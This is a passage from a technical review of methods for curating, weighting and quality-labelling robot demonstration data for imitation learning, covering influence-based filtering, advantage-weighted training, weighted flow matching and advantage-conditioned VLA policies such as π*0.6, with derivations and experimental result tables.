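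In the TuckBox task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the bin, and in the other 40 the operator picked it up and put it down in front of the shelf first. For the test, the researchers changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the robot used pick-and-place more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Demo-SCORE couldn't run because there were no successes to learn from. DemInf and the version of CUPID with the added quality score both gave lower scores to the pick-and-place demonstrations, which were more varied, and the policies trained on their selections kept sliding the bin.

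**Bookshelf.** The robot had to pull out a book, horizontally if it stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top. The 120 demonstrations contained an accidental cue:

| Scene | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone (pull horizontally) | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top (pull vertically) | 20 | 40 |

Three quarters of the recordings with a white background therefore show a horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the original policy often pulled horizontally even when that made the top book fall, and it succeeded 44% of the time. CUPID lowered the scores of the horizontal pulls with a white background, and the policy trained on the rebalanced data succeeded 84% of the time. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present in the failed rollouts, instead of the background.

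On Bookshelf, successes rose from 11 to 21 out of 25, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Deleting demonstrations could fix this copied correlation only because it did not hold in 20 of the recordings.

### Large pretrained models

A few dozen poor demonstrations can harm even a model that has already trained on thousands of hours of robot data. When Agia and colleagues fine-tuned the VLA π0 on the uncurated Figure-8 and TuckBox data, it couldn't complete either task reliably. Success rose significantly when they used the demonstrations that CUPID had chosen for the much smaller diffusion policies. The choices probably transferred because a shaky knot or an unreliable way of moving the bin is a bad example for any policy. A team can therefore score the data with a small policy before fine-tuning a large model.

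Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, made the calculation practical for π0 itself. By compressing each layer's gradients before combining them, and approximating the Hessian more cheaply, they cut the scoring of 50 simulated tasks from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. On six real tasks, with 150 trials for each method, they compared four ways of training one joint policy:

| Training data | Success |
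|---|---|
| All 720 demonstrations | 60.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen by ATHENA | 68.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen at random | 50.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen by quality labels | 47.3% |

The 8-point lead over using all the demonstrations could be due to chance with this many trials. The lead over selecting by quality label is much too large to be chance, and selecting by label did no better than selecting at random.

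### Scoring against held-out demonstrations

Rollouts take robot time, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. QoQ, which Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, introduced, can avoid them by measuring influence on a few held-out demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Let $V$ be the held-out set and $g(s,a)$ the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, scaled to length 1. Each training pair gets the score

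$$\text{QoQ}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in V} g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a),$$

and a demonstration's score is the average over its pairs. Two pairs with similar gradients push the network in the same direction, so training on one should reduce the loss on the other.

The maximum keeps irrelevant comparisons out of the score. A recorded grasp should count as useful if it helps with the held-out grasps, even if it does nothing for opening a door. Averaging over the whole demonstration also matters, because when Lee and colleagues selected individual pairs, the method chose too many grasping moments and dropped reaching motions and some of the less common successful strategies.

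QoQ was tested on robomimic's paired Can recordings, half of which are the deliberate tosses that got misleading scores on the motion measures. With ten successful demonstrations held out, over 99% of the data QoQ kept came from successful recordings. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. In a banana-grasping task on a real robot, where 40 of the 100 recordings were failures, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%, respectively.

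In these tests, QoQ had to separate successful demonstrations from failures, which is easier than ranking successful ones. QoQ also depends on held-out prediction loss, which can favour a misleading cue, as in de Haan and colleagues' Pong test. If the Bookshelf team had held out recordings with the same mix of backgrounds, QoQ could have given high scores to the demonstrations that caused the failures. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the held-out demonstrations with rollouts and subtracting the scores from failed rollouts, which brings the method closer to CUPID. This improved the policy on a cabinet-opening task with 5 successful and 15 failed rollouts.

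In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tackled a harder problem. They had five demonstrations of each of ten target tasks and wanted to add 450 useful ones from a pool of 4,500 recordings of other tasks. With Octo, a small pretrained policy, adding 450 at random gave 30.9% success and adding QoQ's choices gave 29.8%. DataMIL, which fits a model of how the choice of data affects the target tasks, gave 30.8%. Their own method, PICKER, gave 35.3%.

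PICKER runs the pretrained policy on every recording without training it. It looks for recordings where the policy represents the scene much as it does in the target demonstrations and its predicted actions are wrong in the same direction. This took about 2 minutes per target task, compared with 13 for QoQ and 505 for DataMIL. The comparison comes from a competing team. It concerns borrowing data across tasks, so it doesn't contradict QoQ's success at removing failures from a single task.

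### Choosing a set instead of the top of a list

CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it can fill a dataset with near-duplicates. Suppose two almost identical recordings help the robot take a mug from the front of the counter, and a third with a slightly lower score helps it reach behind the kettle. If the dataset has room for only two, CUPID selects the near-duplicates and leaves out the third.

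TUCO, the method from Zhu and colleagues, addresses this by keeping the influence on each rollout separate. For demonstration $i$, let $x_i$ be the list of its influences on all the rollouts, and let $\hat y$ be the list of returns, scaled to length 1. TUCO splits $x_i$ into two parts:

$$x_i=u_i\,\hat y+z_i,\qquad u_i=\hat y^{\top}x_i .$$

The number $u_i$ gives the same ranking as CUPID. The remainder $z_i$ shows which rollouts the demonstration affects. TUCO first removes demonstrations that have almost no connection to success, so that none is chosen just for being unusual. It then adds demonstrations one at a time, favouring those with a high $u_i$ and a $z_i$ unlike those of the demonstrations already chosen.

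Zhu and colleagues designed TUCO for choosing simulated demonstrations to train alongside a few real ones. They used ten successful real rollouts per task both to score the simulated data and as the real training data, and kept 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations. Average success over three tasks, with 40 trials each, was:

| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| 10 real demonstrations only | 16.7% |
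| 10 real and all 1,200 simulated | 25.8% |
| 10 real and 600 chosen at random | 25.8% |
| 10 real and 600 chosen by CUPID | 73.3% |
| 10 real and 600 chosen by TUCO | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from scoring demonstrations by influence. In a separate simulated comparison, considering the set as a whole added only 2.1 points on average, though it added more when few demonstrations could be kept.

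On Square, TUCO used half of the original training set and did better than training on all of it. It also beat CUPID by 14.2 points. Some of the Square demonstrations were therefore unnecessary, but ranking demonstrations one by one did not identify them.

### Running this on a real dataset

CUPID only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, which takes fewer rollouts than estimating each demonstration's effect precisely. In Agia and colleagues' tests, the rankings stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square and after 50 to 100 on Transport. Most teams already run this many to evaluate a policy, and can reuse them if they saved the observations and actions. A policy trained on the curated data then needs new rollouts.

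Running CUPID on a small policy takes no more compute than one extra training run. For a large model, a team can reuse the demonstrations chosen with a small policy or compute gradients for only part of the network. Lee and colleagues found that using only the layers that produce actions identified successful demonstrations as accurately as using the whole network.

**How many to drop.** None of these methods reliably gives the right number. Xu and colleagues trained π0.5, a successor to π0, on subsets that they had chosen using π0. Average success over 50 simulated tasks depended heavily on how much they removed:

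| Share removed | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 41.3% | 52.5% | 50.7% | 48.8% | 40.3% | 27.3% |

Removing 10% is a sensible first trial, followed by 25% and 50% if the success rate doesn't fall. Each trial needs a comparison with a random cut of the same size, because on Lift even a random cut might do no harm. Small datasets benefit less from removal. When Xu and colleagues used five or ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations each, every method did worse with half the data than with all of it.

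**Rare strategies.** Suppose 10 of the operators' 300 recordings show a two-step way of getting a mug out from behind the kettle. If the policy never tries it, the rollouts contain few actions that those recordings could influence, so their scores will probably be close to zero. If the policy tries it and fails because ten examples weren't enough, their scores will be negative. Either way, the filter may delete a sound strategy that needed more recordings. Chen and colleagues note that strategies can fail because they are underrepresented. They recommend Demo-SCORE for the final stage of training but not for pretraining, where a wider range of data may help.

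The rollouts also need to cover the conditions in which the robot will work. CUPID favoured pick-and-place on TuckBox because the team had tested with the altered bin. With the original bin, sliding would probably have succeeded, and the 40 demonstrations that the policy later needed might have looked unnecessary. Before deleting a group of similar demonstrations, the engineer should run a few rollouts in the situations those demonstrations were meant to cover.

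## Weighting demonstrations by quality while fitting the model

Filtering gives every demonstration a weight of one or zero. An engineer can also use weights in between, so that the model learns mostly from the good recordings and a little from the rest. Borderline recordings then don't have to be either fully kept or discarded, and poor ones can still help a policy learn from images, as in the pen-in-cup test. The method needs a quality score for each demonstration or action chunk, which can come from a measured reward, a person's labels or a learned estimate of progress.

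### Deriving the weights

Let $p_D(A\mid s)$ be the density with which the demonstrators produced action chunk $A$ in state $s$, and let $\omega(s,A)$ be the chunk's quality. The goal is a new distribution $p$ with higher average quality that stays close to the data:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim p}\big[\omega(s,A)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_D\big)\le\delta .$$

Without the constraint, $p$ would put all its probability on the highest-scoring chunk, which could be one that nobody has tried and whose score is far too high.

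To solve this, charge a price $T$ for each unit of divergence and add a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the total probability at one. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(A\mid s)$ to zero gives

$$\omega(s,A)-T\Big(\log\frac{p(A\mid s)}{p_D(A\mid s)}+1\Big)-\lambda=0 ,$$

and rearranging gives

$$p^\star(A\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\;p_D(A\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\omega(s,A)/T\big),$$

where $Z(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best compromise is the demonstrators' own distribution, with each chunk scaled up or down according to its quality.

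The network still has to learn $p^\star$. Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the policy, and the same objective works with $p^\star$ as the target. Nobody has samples from $p^\star$, but the recordings are samples from $p_D$, and multiplying each one by $\exp(\omega/T)/Z(s)$ corrects for the difference. Leaving out $Z(s)$, as most methods do, gives the weighted likelihood

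$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(\omega_n/T)\,\log p_\theta(A_n\mid s_n).$$

This is ordinary behaviour cloning with a multiplier on each example.

### Choosing the temperature

The price $T$ is usually called the temperature. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on the best-scoring data. In the two-operator example, 62% of the grasps were clean. With a quality of 1 for a clean grasp and 0 for a fumble, the ideal weighted model grasps cleanly at these rates:

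| Temperature | Weight of a clean grasp relative to a fumble | Clean grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 99.6% |

The effect of the temperature $T$ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $T$ by ten, so a value from a published method won't carry over to a different scorer. Setting $T$ to the standard deviation of the scores is a mild starting point, which gives a recording one standard deviation above the average 2.7 times the weight of an average one.

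Lower temperatures use less of the data. Suppose one of 50 demonstrations scores 1.0 and the other 49 score 0.8. At $T=0.05$ the best one gets $e^{4}\approx 55$ times the weight of each of the others, so it counts for more than all 49 together. A standard measure of how much data remains is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_n w_n\big)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2},$$

which here is about 3.5 demonstrations. If a small difference in score reflects an error by the scorer, the model has then learned mostly from a recording that was no better than the rest. Computing $N_{\text{eff}}$ before training takes seconds, and a value far below the number of good demonstrations is a sign that $T$ is too low.

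### Comparing chunks from the same state

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) turned this kind of weighting into a simple reinforcement learning method made of two supervised learning steps. It first fits a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the average return from each state. It then fits the policy with weights

$$w=\exp\!\Big(\frac{R-V(s)}{T}\Big),$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action. The difference $R-V(s)$ is called the advantage, and it measures how much better things went than usual from that state. An older method, reward-weighted regression, used the return without subtracting anything.

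Subtracting $V(s)$ doesn't change $p^\star$, because it scales the weights of all chunks in a given state by the same factor, which $Z(s)$ cancels. But the training objective leaves out $Z(s)$, so the subtraction changes how much weight each state gets in training.

For example, suppose two grasps from the front of the counter earned returns of 1.0 and 0.8, and two from behind the kettle earned 0.4 and 0.2. At $T=0.1$, the better grasp in each pair gets 7.4 times the weight of the worse one. But weighting by return also gives the front pair about 400 times the total weight of the pair from behind the kettle, so the network learns almost nothing about the harder position. Subtracting each position's average return (0.9 and 0.3) before weighting gives both pairs the same weights, 2.7 for the better grasp and 0.37 for the worse one.

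An engineer can add up the weights for each starting position or stage of the task. If the hard ones have almost no weight, the scores are measuring difficulty as well as skill. Very large advantages can still dominate training, so implementations usually cap the weights.

### Skill Preferences

Advantages require rewards, and most demonstrations have none. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward with human judgements in Skill Preferences (SkiP), and they weighted the training of a skill model instead of a policy. SkiP follows SPiRL in compressing action chunks into skills, but it adds a quality score:

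1. A teacher labels 10% of the trajectories as preferred or not preferred.
2. A classifier learns from those labels to output $P_\psi(\tau)$, the probability that the teacher would prefer a given piece of behaviour $\tau$.
3. The classifier scores the whole dataset, including the 90% without labels.
4. A variational autoencoder learns skills from all the data, with each example's objective multiplied by its score:

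$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[P_\psi(\tau)\Big(\log p(\mathbf a\mid s,z)+\beta\big(\log p(z)-\log q(z\mid\tau)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf a$ is the action chunk, $z$ is the skill, and the two terms in the inner brackets serve the same purposes as the two terms of SPiRL's loss.

In the derivation, SkiP's quality score is $\omega=\log P_\psi$, so the general weight is

$$\exp\!\big(\log P_\psi(\tau)/T\big)=P_\psi(\tau)^{1/T},$$

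and multiplying by the plain classifier output corresponds to $T=1$. Suppose half the data is good and scores 0.9, while the other half is bad and scores 0.1. At $T=1$ the good half gets $0.9/(0.9+0.1)=90\%$ of the weight. At $T=0.5$ the scores are squared, and it gets $0.81/(0.81+0.01)\approx 99\%$.

That difference compounds when skills run one after another. If a subtask takes ten skills and the robot initially draws them at random from what it has learned, all ten come from the good half about 0.1% of the time without weighting, 35% at $T=1$ and 88% at $T=0.5$.

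In its second phase, SkiP uses reinforcement learning to choose skills for a new task, again without a hand-written reward. The teacher sees two stretches of the robot's behaviour, each five skills long, and picks the one that made more progress. A network $\hat R(s,z)$ learns to predict a reward for each skill so that the totals explain those choices:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_0)=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat R(s^1_t,z^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat R(s^0_t,z^0_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat R(s^1_t,z^1_t)} .$$

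This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the model gives a 73% probability that the teacher will choose the first stretch. After each round of comparisons, SkiP recalculates the rewards for all stored experience and continues training the high-level policy.

### What the kitchen experiment tested

Wang and colleagues built a deliberately poor dataset for the simulated kitchen by combining 601 expert trajectories with 601 from a policy that moved at random. They gave SkiP 120 labels, and it learned skills of ten steps each. They then tested it on six tasks that required one, two or three subtasks in a row, such as moving the kettle and turning on a burner.

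The robot couldn't solve any of the six tasks when its skills were trained without weights, even though the reinforcement learning phase was the same. With weights, it solved most of them. On five of the six it eventually matched an oracle, a version of SPiRL that had only the expert trajectories and the true reward. Most tasks needed another 300 to 1,000 comparisons in the second phase, and tripling the number of labels made little difference.

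SkiP also beat two methods that used single actions instead of skills, although both had the clean data and one had the true reward. On five of the six tasks, rewards based on comparisons worked better than rewards based on labels of whether a subtask had succeeded.

The experiment shows that a skill model can be useless if half its data is random motion, and that a few labels can fix it. It doesn't show that weighting works for ordinary human faults. A random policy's trajectories look nothing like an expert's, and a simulated teacher labelled them without error. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first phase needed few labels because structured motion is easy to tell from noise. They compared weighted and unweighted skills over only three training runs. They also didn't try deleting the trajectories that the classifier rejected, which might have worked just as well because the classifier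 was so accurate.

With subtler faults, the classifier's scores would be closer together. If it gave clean grasps 0.6 and slightly clumsy ones 0.4, an equal mixture would become only 60% clean at $T=1$. Lowering the temperature increases the difference in weights, but it also magnifies the effect of the classifier's mistakes.

Human teachers also make more mistakes when the behaviours are similar. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare videos of simulated robots running or walking. The participants' choices agreed less with the true ranking as the difference in return shrank from 500 points to 100 and then to 10. Mu and colleagues also show that a common method, asking about the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, tends to select nearly equal pairs. They got better results by comparing clearly different skills. In the mug task, a teacher will probably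 compare a handle grasp with a rim grasp more reliably than two handle grasps a few millimetres apart.

### Later work on learning skills from imperfect data

In *Self-Improving Skill Learning for Robust Skill-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested skill learning with less extreme noise by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an expert's actions in the simulated kitchen. Their method, SISL, practises on a set of related tasks before adapting to a new one. It predicts the return each old trajectory would earn on the practice tasks and samples trajectories in proportion to $\exp(\text{return}/T)$. It also explores near the old data and adds its best new trajectories to the training set. SiMPL also practises on related tasks but never updates its skills. The table gives the average return on new tasks, with one point for each subtask completed.

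| Noise in the expert's actions | SPiRL | SiMPL | SISL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 3.40 | 3.97 |
| 0.1 | 3.37 | 3.76 | 3.91 |
| 0.2 | 2.06 | 2.18 | 3.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 3.48 |

A little noise seems to have helped SPiRL and SiMPL, and Lee, Bae and colleagues attribute this to more varied trajectories. Both did much worse with more noise. SISL's advantage comes partly from its new data, but in a separate test, sampling the old trajectories uniformly also hurt its performance. Setting the temperature too low (0.1) or too high (2.0) hurt it too. The best value was 1.0 in the kitchen and 0.5 in a maze, roughly in line with the range of returns in each.

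*Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Anakewat, Osa and Harada, 2026) comes closer to SkiP. Its method, QDOS, trains a variational autoencoder on 20-step chunks with weights proportional to $\exp(\text{advantage}/T)$, so it needs data with rewards. The paper compares QDOS with SUPE, which learns skills from the same data without weights. In a task where a four-legged robot pushes a ball to a goal, QDOS scored 80 out of 100 and SUPE scored 27. On one kitchen dataset QDOS scored 100 and SUPE 85. On another they scored 86 and 83, a difference well within the variation between runs.

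QDOS also has a term that encourages varied skills, and its results depend on how strong that term is. Of two settings, the one that worked better on the ball task lowered the score on the first kitchen dataset from 100 to 83. QDOS differs from SUPE in both the weights and the variety term, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain came from weighting. On clean pick-and-place data, QDOS approached SUPE's performance as Anakewat and colleagues turned the variety term down, and they describe this as a failure case.

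*Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2023) combines a small clean dataset with a large noisy one in another way. It learns skills of varying quality from all the data, then uses only the clean set to train the controller that chooses among them. The bad skills remain available, but the controller is given no examples of choosing them.

Random noise is still a poor substitute for the faults in human demonstrations. *AWLS* (2026) found that advantage-weighted policies held up better than plain cloning as the share of noisy demonstrations rose, but notes that noise around an expert's actions leaves out hesitation, repeated grasps, indirect paths and pauses. Such noise averages out to the right action, whereas a person who takes an indirect path does so deliberately and may do it every time.

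### Weighting real human demonstrations

The best evidence on ordinary human faults comes from training whole policies. For *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded 200 hours of people folding T-shirts with two teleoperated arms. The recordings varied greatly in quality and length, so the researchers weighted each action chunk by how much progress it made. A single weight for each recording would have treated a fumble and the recovery after it alike.

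They first trained a model to estimate progress from the camera images and joint positions. To create the training labels, annotators marked where each stage began and ended, and the researchers gave each stage a fixed share of the progress scale based on its average length. Elapsed time would have been a bad label because a fully flattened shirt could appear anywhere from 20% to 80% of the way through a recording.

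Let $r$ be the estimated progress during a chunk, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the average and standard deviation of $r$, and $\kappa$ a threshold for clearly good progress. The weight is

$$w=\begin{cases}1 & r>\kappa,\\[2pt] \mathrm{clip}\Big(\dfrac{r-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\Big) & 0\le r\le\kappa,\\[6pt] 0 & r<0 ,\end{cases}$$

where "clip" limits the result to between 0 and 1. This rule is linear instead of exponential, so no single chunk can dominate the training. Suppose a typical chunk of the mug task advances it by 1%, with a standard deviation of 1%, and $\kappa$ is 2%. A typical chunk gets a weight of 0.5 and a pause gets 0.25. Knocking the mug over gets zero, but standing it up again can get the full weight of 1, so the policy can learn the recovery without the mistake.

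Chen, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned π0 in four ways and ran 12 trials of each task with each policy:

| Training data | Shirt already flat | Shirt crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, unweighted | 8% | 0% |
| The 20 hours of folds finished within two minutes, unweighted | 58% | 0% |
| All 200 hours, weighted by an older progress model | 50% | 25% |
| All 200 hours, weighted by SARM | 83% | 67% |

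SARM's lead over unweighted training is far too large to be chance. On flat shirts, choosing the quickest demonstrations did nearly as well as SARM, and with 12 trials the gap of three successes could easily be luck. Choosing the quickest didn't work at all on crumpled shirts, probably because badly crumpled shirts take longer to flatten, so the two-minute limit excluded many of the recordings the policy needed.

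The weaker results with the older progress model show how much the benefit of weighting depends on the scores. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence on two tasks, assembling a model aeroplane and a model car, which each take three to five minutes. The policies were trained on 20 demonstrations and 12 trajectories collected while correcting an earlier policy. Weighting by Grana's progress estimates gave 58% success on each task, compared with 42% for unweighted training. Weighting by SARM2, a later version of SARM, was no better than unweighted training, with 33% success on the aeroplane and 42% on the car.

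In a second round, Cao and colleagues replaced the extra trajectories with 12 successful rollouts. Weighting raised success from 50% to 75% on the aeroplane and from 42% to 67% on the car. Because all the new rollouts had succeeded, success labels couldn't have separated good ones from bad, so the benefit must have come from scoring the chunks within them. With only 12 trials per policy, none of these differences is convincing alone. Across all four comparisons, the weighted policies succeeded in 31 of 48 trials and the unweighted ones in 21, which is moderately strong evidence for weighting.

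Progress scores can be wrong in predictable ways. Waiting for the cupboard door to stop swinging and backing the arm away for a better grasp make no visible progress, so both may lose weight even when they are correct. Grana measures progress against a list of subtasks in the user's preferred order, so if the list begins with opening the cupboard, a demonstration that starts by picking up the mug may appear to make no progress at first. Watching video of the lowest-weighted chunks is a quick way to find such cases.

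Several teams have tried to make the scores easier to produce or more sensitive to mistakes. *ARM* (2026) asks annotators only whether the robot is making progress in the task, losing progress or standing still, and reports 99.4% success at folding towels with the resulting weights. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) learns its weights from retries in the demonstrations, to suppress the mistakes that led to those retries. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) searches backwards from the goal through a graph instead of training a progress model.

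### Weighted flow matching

The weighted likelihood contains $\log p_\theta$, which is expensive to compute for a flow-matching policy. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid this by putting the weight directly on the flow-matching loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,s)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2\Big],\qquad w=\exp(\alpha R).$$

As before, $x_1$ is the demonstrated chunk, $x_0$ is noise and $x_t$ is a mixture of the two. The scaling parameter $\alpha$ plays the part of $1/T$. Pfrommer and colleagues rely on a result from work on image generation, which says that a perfectly trained model then has the density

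$$p(A\mid s)\;\propto\; w(s,A)\,p_D(A\mid s).$$

This is the same $p^\star$ as in the derivation. If the engineer then samples new chunks from the trained model, weights them and trains again, the weights multiply. After $E$ rounds,

$$p_E(A\mid s)\;\propto\; w(s,A)^{E}\,p_D(A\mid s).$$

With $\alpha=1$, the share of clean grasps rises from 62% to 82% after one round, 92% after two and 99.6% after five. Five rounds have exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.2. In the limit, the policy always chooses the best chunk it has. Pfrommer and colleagues consider this desirable for a robot with a fixed reward, though it would be a defect in an image generator, which needs variety.

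The formula also shows why weighting can close a variation gap but not a support gap. If $p_D(A\mid s)$ is zero, the product is zero however large the weight. More rounds of training on the model's own samples won't change that.

Pfrommer and colleagues therefore change the actions during data collection. Independent noise at every step would make the motion jerky and explore inefficiently, so they add smooth, bell-shaped bumps to each action signal. Each bump has a random centre and height and spans a sixteenth to a quarter of the chunk. They also stretch or shrink the chunk's duration, which the policy predicts along with the actions, so that the policy can discover faster motions. They run the altered chunks on the robot, score them with the reward, and add them to the training set. A useful new action then has some density, which later rounds can increase.

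### Comparing chunks within a group

A large $\alpha$ eventually made this method worse on some of the rewards. Pfrommer and colleagues suspect that a few high-reward chunks then dominate the training, and the policy repeats them whatever it observes. This is the same problem as the grasps at the front of the counter crowding out those behind the kettle. Their second method solves it by comparing only chunks for the same observation, an approach called group relative policy optimisation:

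1. Take an observation and sample ten chunks from the current policy.
2. Add random bumps to each one.
3. Predict each chunk's reward $r_i$ with a separate network trained on rewards from earlier rollouts.
4. Subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation to get an advantage $a_i$.
5. Train the flow-matching policy on the ten chunks with weights $\exp(2a_i)$.

A chunk at its group's average gets a weight of 1, a chunk one standard deviation above it gets 7.4, and a chunk one standard deviation below it gets 0.14. The method saves rollouts because it can try many altered chunks without running any of them. However, the policy may find chunks that the reward network overrates, so when performance stops improving, the robot collects new rollouts, and their measured rewards are used to correct the network.

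Pfrommer and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal, under six rewards. One penalised only the final distance from the goal. The other five each added one penalty, for time, speed on arrival, hitting a wall, facing the wrong way or large control inputs. They started with 30,000 demonstrations from a simple controller with randomly chosen settings, then collected more data in ten rounds. Each round enlarged the training set by a fifth, so it ended up about six times its original size.

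Both methods clearly beat the demonstrator and plain imitation on all six rewards, and the group-relative method did better than the simpler weighted method every time. Its cost was generally 50% to 85% lower than that of plain imitation. With enough data, strong exploration maintained or improved the group-relative method's results. For the weighted method, exploration helped mainly when the reward required stopping at the goal, which the demonstrator never did.

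These conditions are easier than those in a kitchen. The vehicle's state was fully visible, the reward was a known formula, and each test lasted for only one action chunk, so the experiment didn't test how errors build up over a long task. A real arm also couldn't safely try such large random changes near a cupboard door without limits on its speed and force.

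## Labelling quality and asking the model for its best

Weighting changes how much each recording counts during training, but nothing in the finished model marks which behaviours came from the good recordings. An engineer can instead keep all the data at full weight and label each episode or segment with how well it went. The policy takes this label as an input along with the camera images and the instruction. When the robot runs, the engineer sets the label to its best value.

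### How a label shifts the distribution

Let $q$ be the label. Training maximises $\sum_n\log p_\theta(A_n\mid s_n,q_n)$, so the ideal policy for a given label is the demonstrators' distribution over the chunks that carry it. Bayes' rule relates this to the original distribution:

$$p_D(A\mid s,\text{good})=p_D(A\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{good}\mid s,A)}{P(\text{good}\mid s)} .$$

In the two-operator example, 62% of the grasps were clean. Suppose an annotator labels 90% of the clean grasps as good, but also 20% of the fumbles. Asking for "good" then gives a clean grasp with probability

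$$\frac{0.62\times0.9}{0.62\times0.9+0.38\times0.2}\approx 88\% .$$

Asking for "bad" gives 17%. Perfect labels would give 100%, and labels chosen by coin toss would leave the rate at 62%.

Weighting each chunk by its probability of a good label leads to the same distribution, so the two methods would agree with unlimited data. They differ when data is limited, because labelling keeps fumbled recordings at full weight. Those recordings still help the network recognise mugs and learn what can follow a fumble, without making fumbles more likely when the engineer asks for "good".

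A technique from image generation, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the request. Training leaves out the label at random, so that one network learns the distribution both with and without it. At run time the two combine as

$$\hat p(A\mid s)\;\propto\;p(A\mid s)\left(\frac{p(A\mid s,\text{good})}{p(A\mid s)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives the ordinary request, and higher values exaggerate the label's effect. In the example, each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a clean grasp by $0.9/0.2=4.5$, so raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 increases the rate from 88% to 97%. A flow or diffusion policy approximates this by computing its sampling direction with and without the label, then extrapolating from the unlabelled direction past the labelled one.

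### Mistaking luck for skill

The idea grew out of return-conditioned policies such as Decision Transformer (2021). These policies learn from recorded actions, each labelled with the return that followed it, and the user asks for a high return at run time.

Asking a policy for a high return fails when the return depends on luck. Suppose operators usually place the mug carefully, which always gives a return of 0.9. Occasionally they toss it into the cupboard, which gives 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Every recording with a return of 1 is a toss, so a policy asked for a return of 1 tosses the mug every time and averages 0.1. More data doesn't help, because the policy has correctly learned which action preceded the highest returns.

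The remedy is to label an action by its average return. By that measure, the toss is a bad action even when it works. In a task with no randomness, the two labels agree.

### π*0.6: labels from a value function

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a VLA from Physical Intelligence that uses averages of this kind. Its labels come from a value function:

1. A person records whether each episode succeeded. Every step costs 1 and a failure costs a large extra penalty, so in a successful episode the return from any moment is minus the number of steps left.
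2. A second network learns to predict that return from the images and the instruction.
3. The advantage of an action is the reward over the next 50 steps, plus the predicted value at the end of them, minus the predicted value at the start.
4. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the text "Advantage: positive" goes into the policy's input. Otherwise the text is "Advantage: negative".

Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to go, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is $-50-330+400=+20$, because the robot progressed faster than expected. If the function still predicts 390 after a fumble, the advantage is −40. At 50 commands a second, only about one second of luck enters the label directly. During pretraining, the team used the return of the whole episode instead, which takes less compute but makes the label depend more on luck. They found that this worked well enough with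 large, varied data.

The threshold plays a similar role to the temperature in weighting. Amin and colleagues set it so that about 30% of the pretraining demonstrations counted as positive, and about 40% of the robot's own rollouts in later rounds. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they lowered the share to about 10%.

After pretraining the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the team fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task, with every label set to positive. The robot then practised the task, and in most tasks a person sometimes took over to correct it. The team added these episodes to the data, retrained the value function and the policy from their pretrained versions, and repeated the process if necessary. They labelled every correction positive, which assumes that people make good corrections.

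Robot experience more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) and roughly halved failures on two tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 episodes without corrections raised throughput by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections. Throughput on that task fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second.

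For the T-shirts and shorts task, the team also trained a policy on the same data using advantage-weighted regression. This policy succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly. The team argues that weighting discards or nearly discards much of the data. The comparison favours labels over weights, but it covers only one task and uses the team's own implementation of advantage-weighted regression.

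Another test aimed to remove one fault, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the policy met a strict standard 97% of the time. According to the main text, this needed no human interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot's own practice.

### π0.7: speed, quality and mistakes

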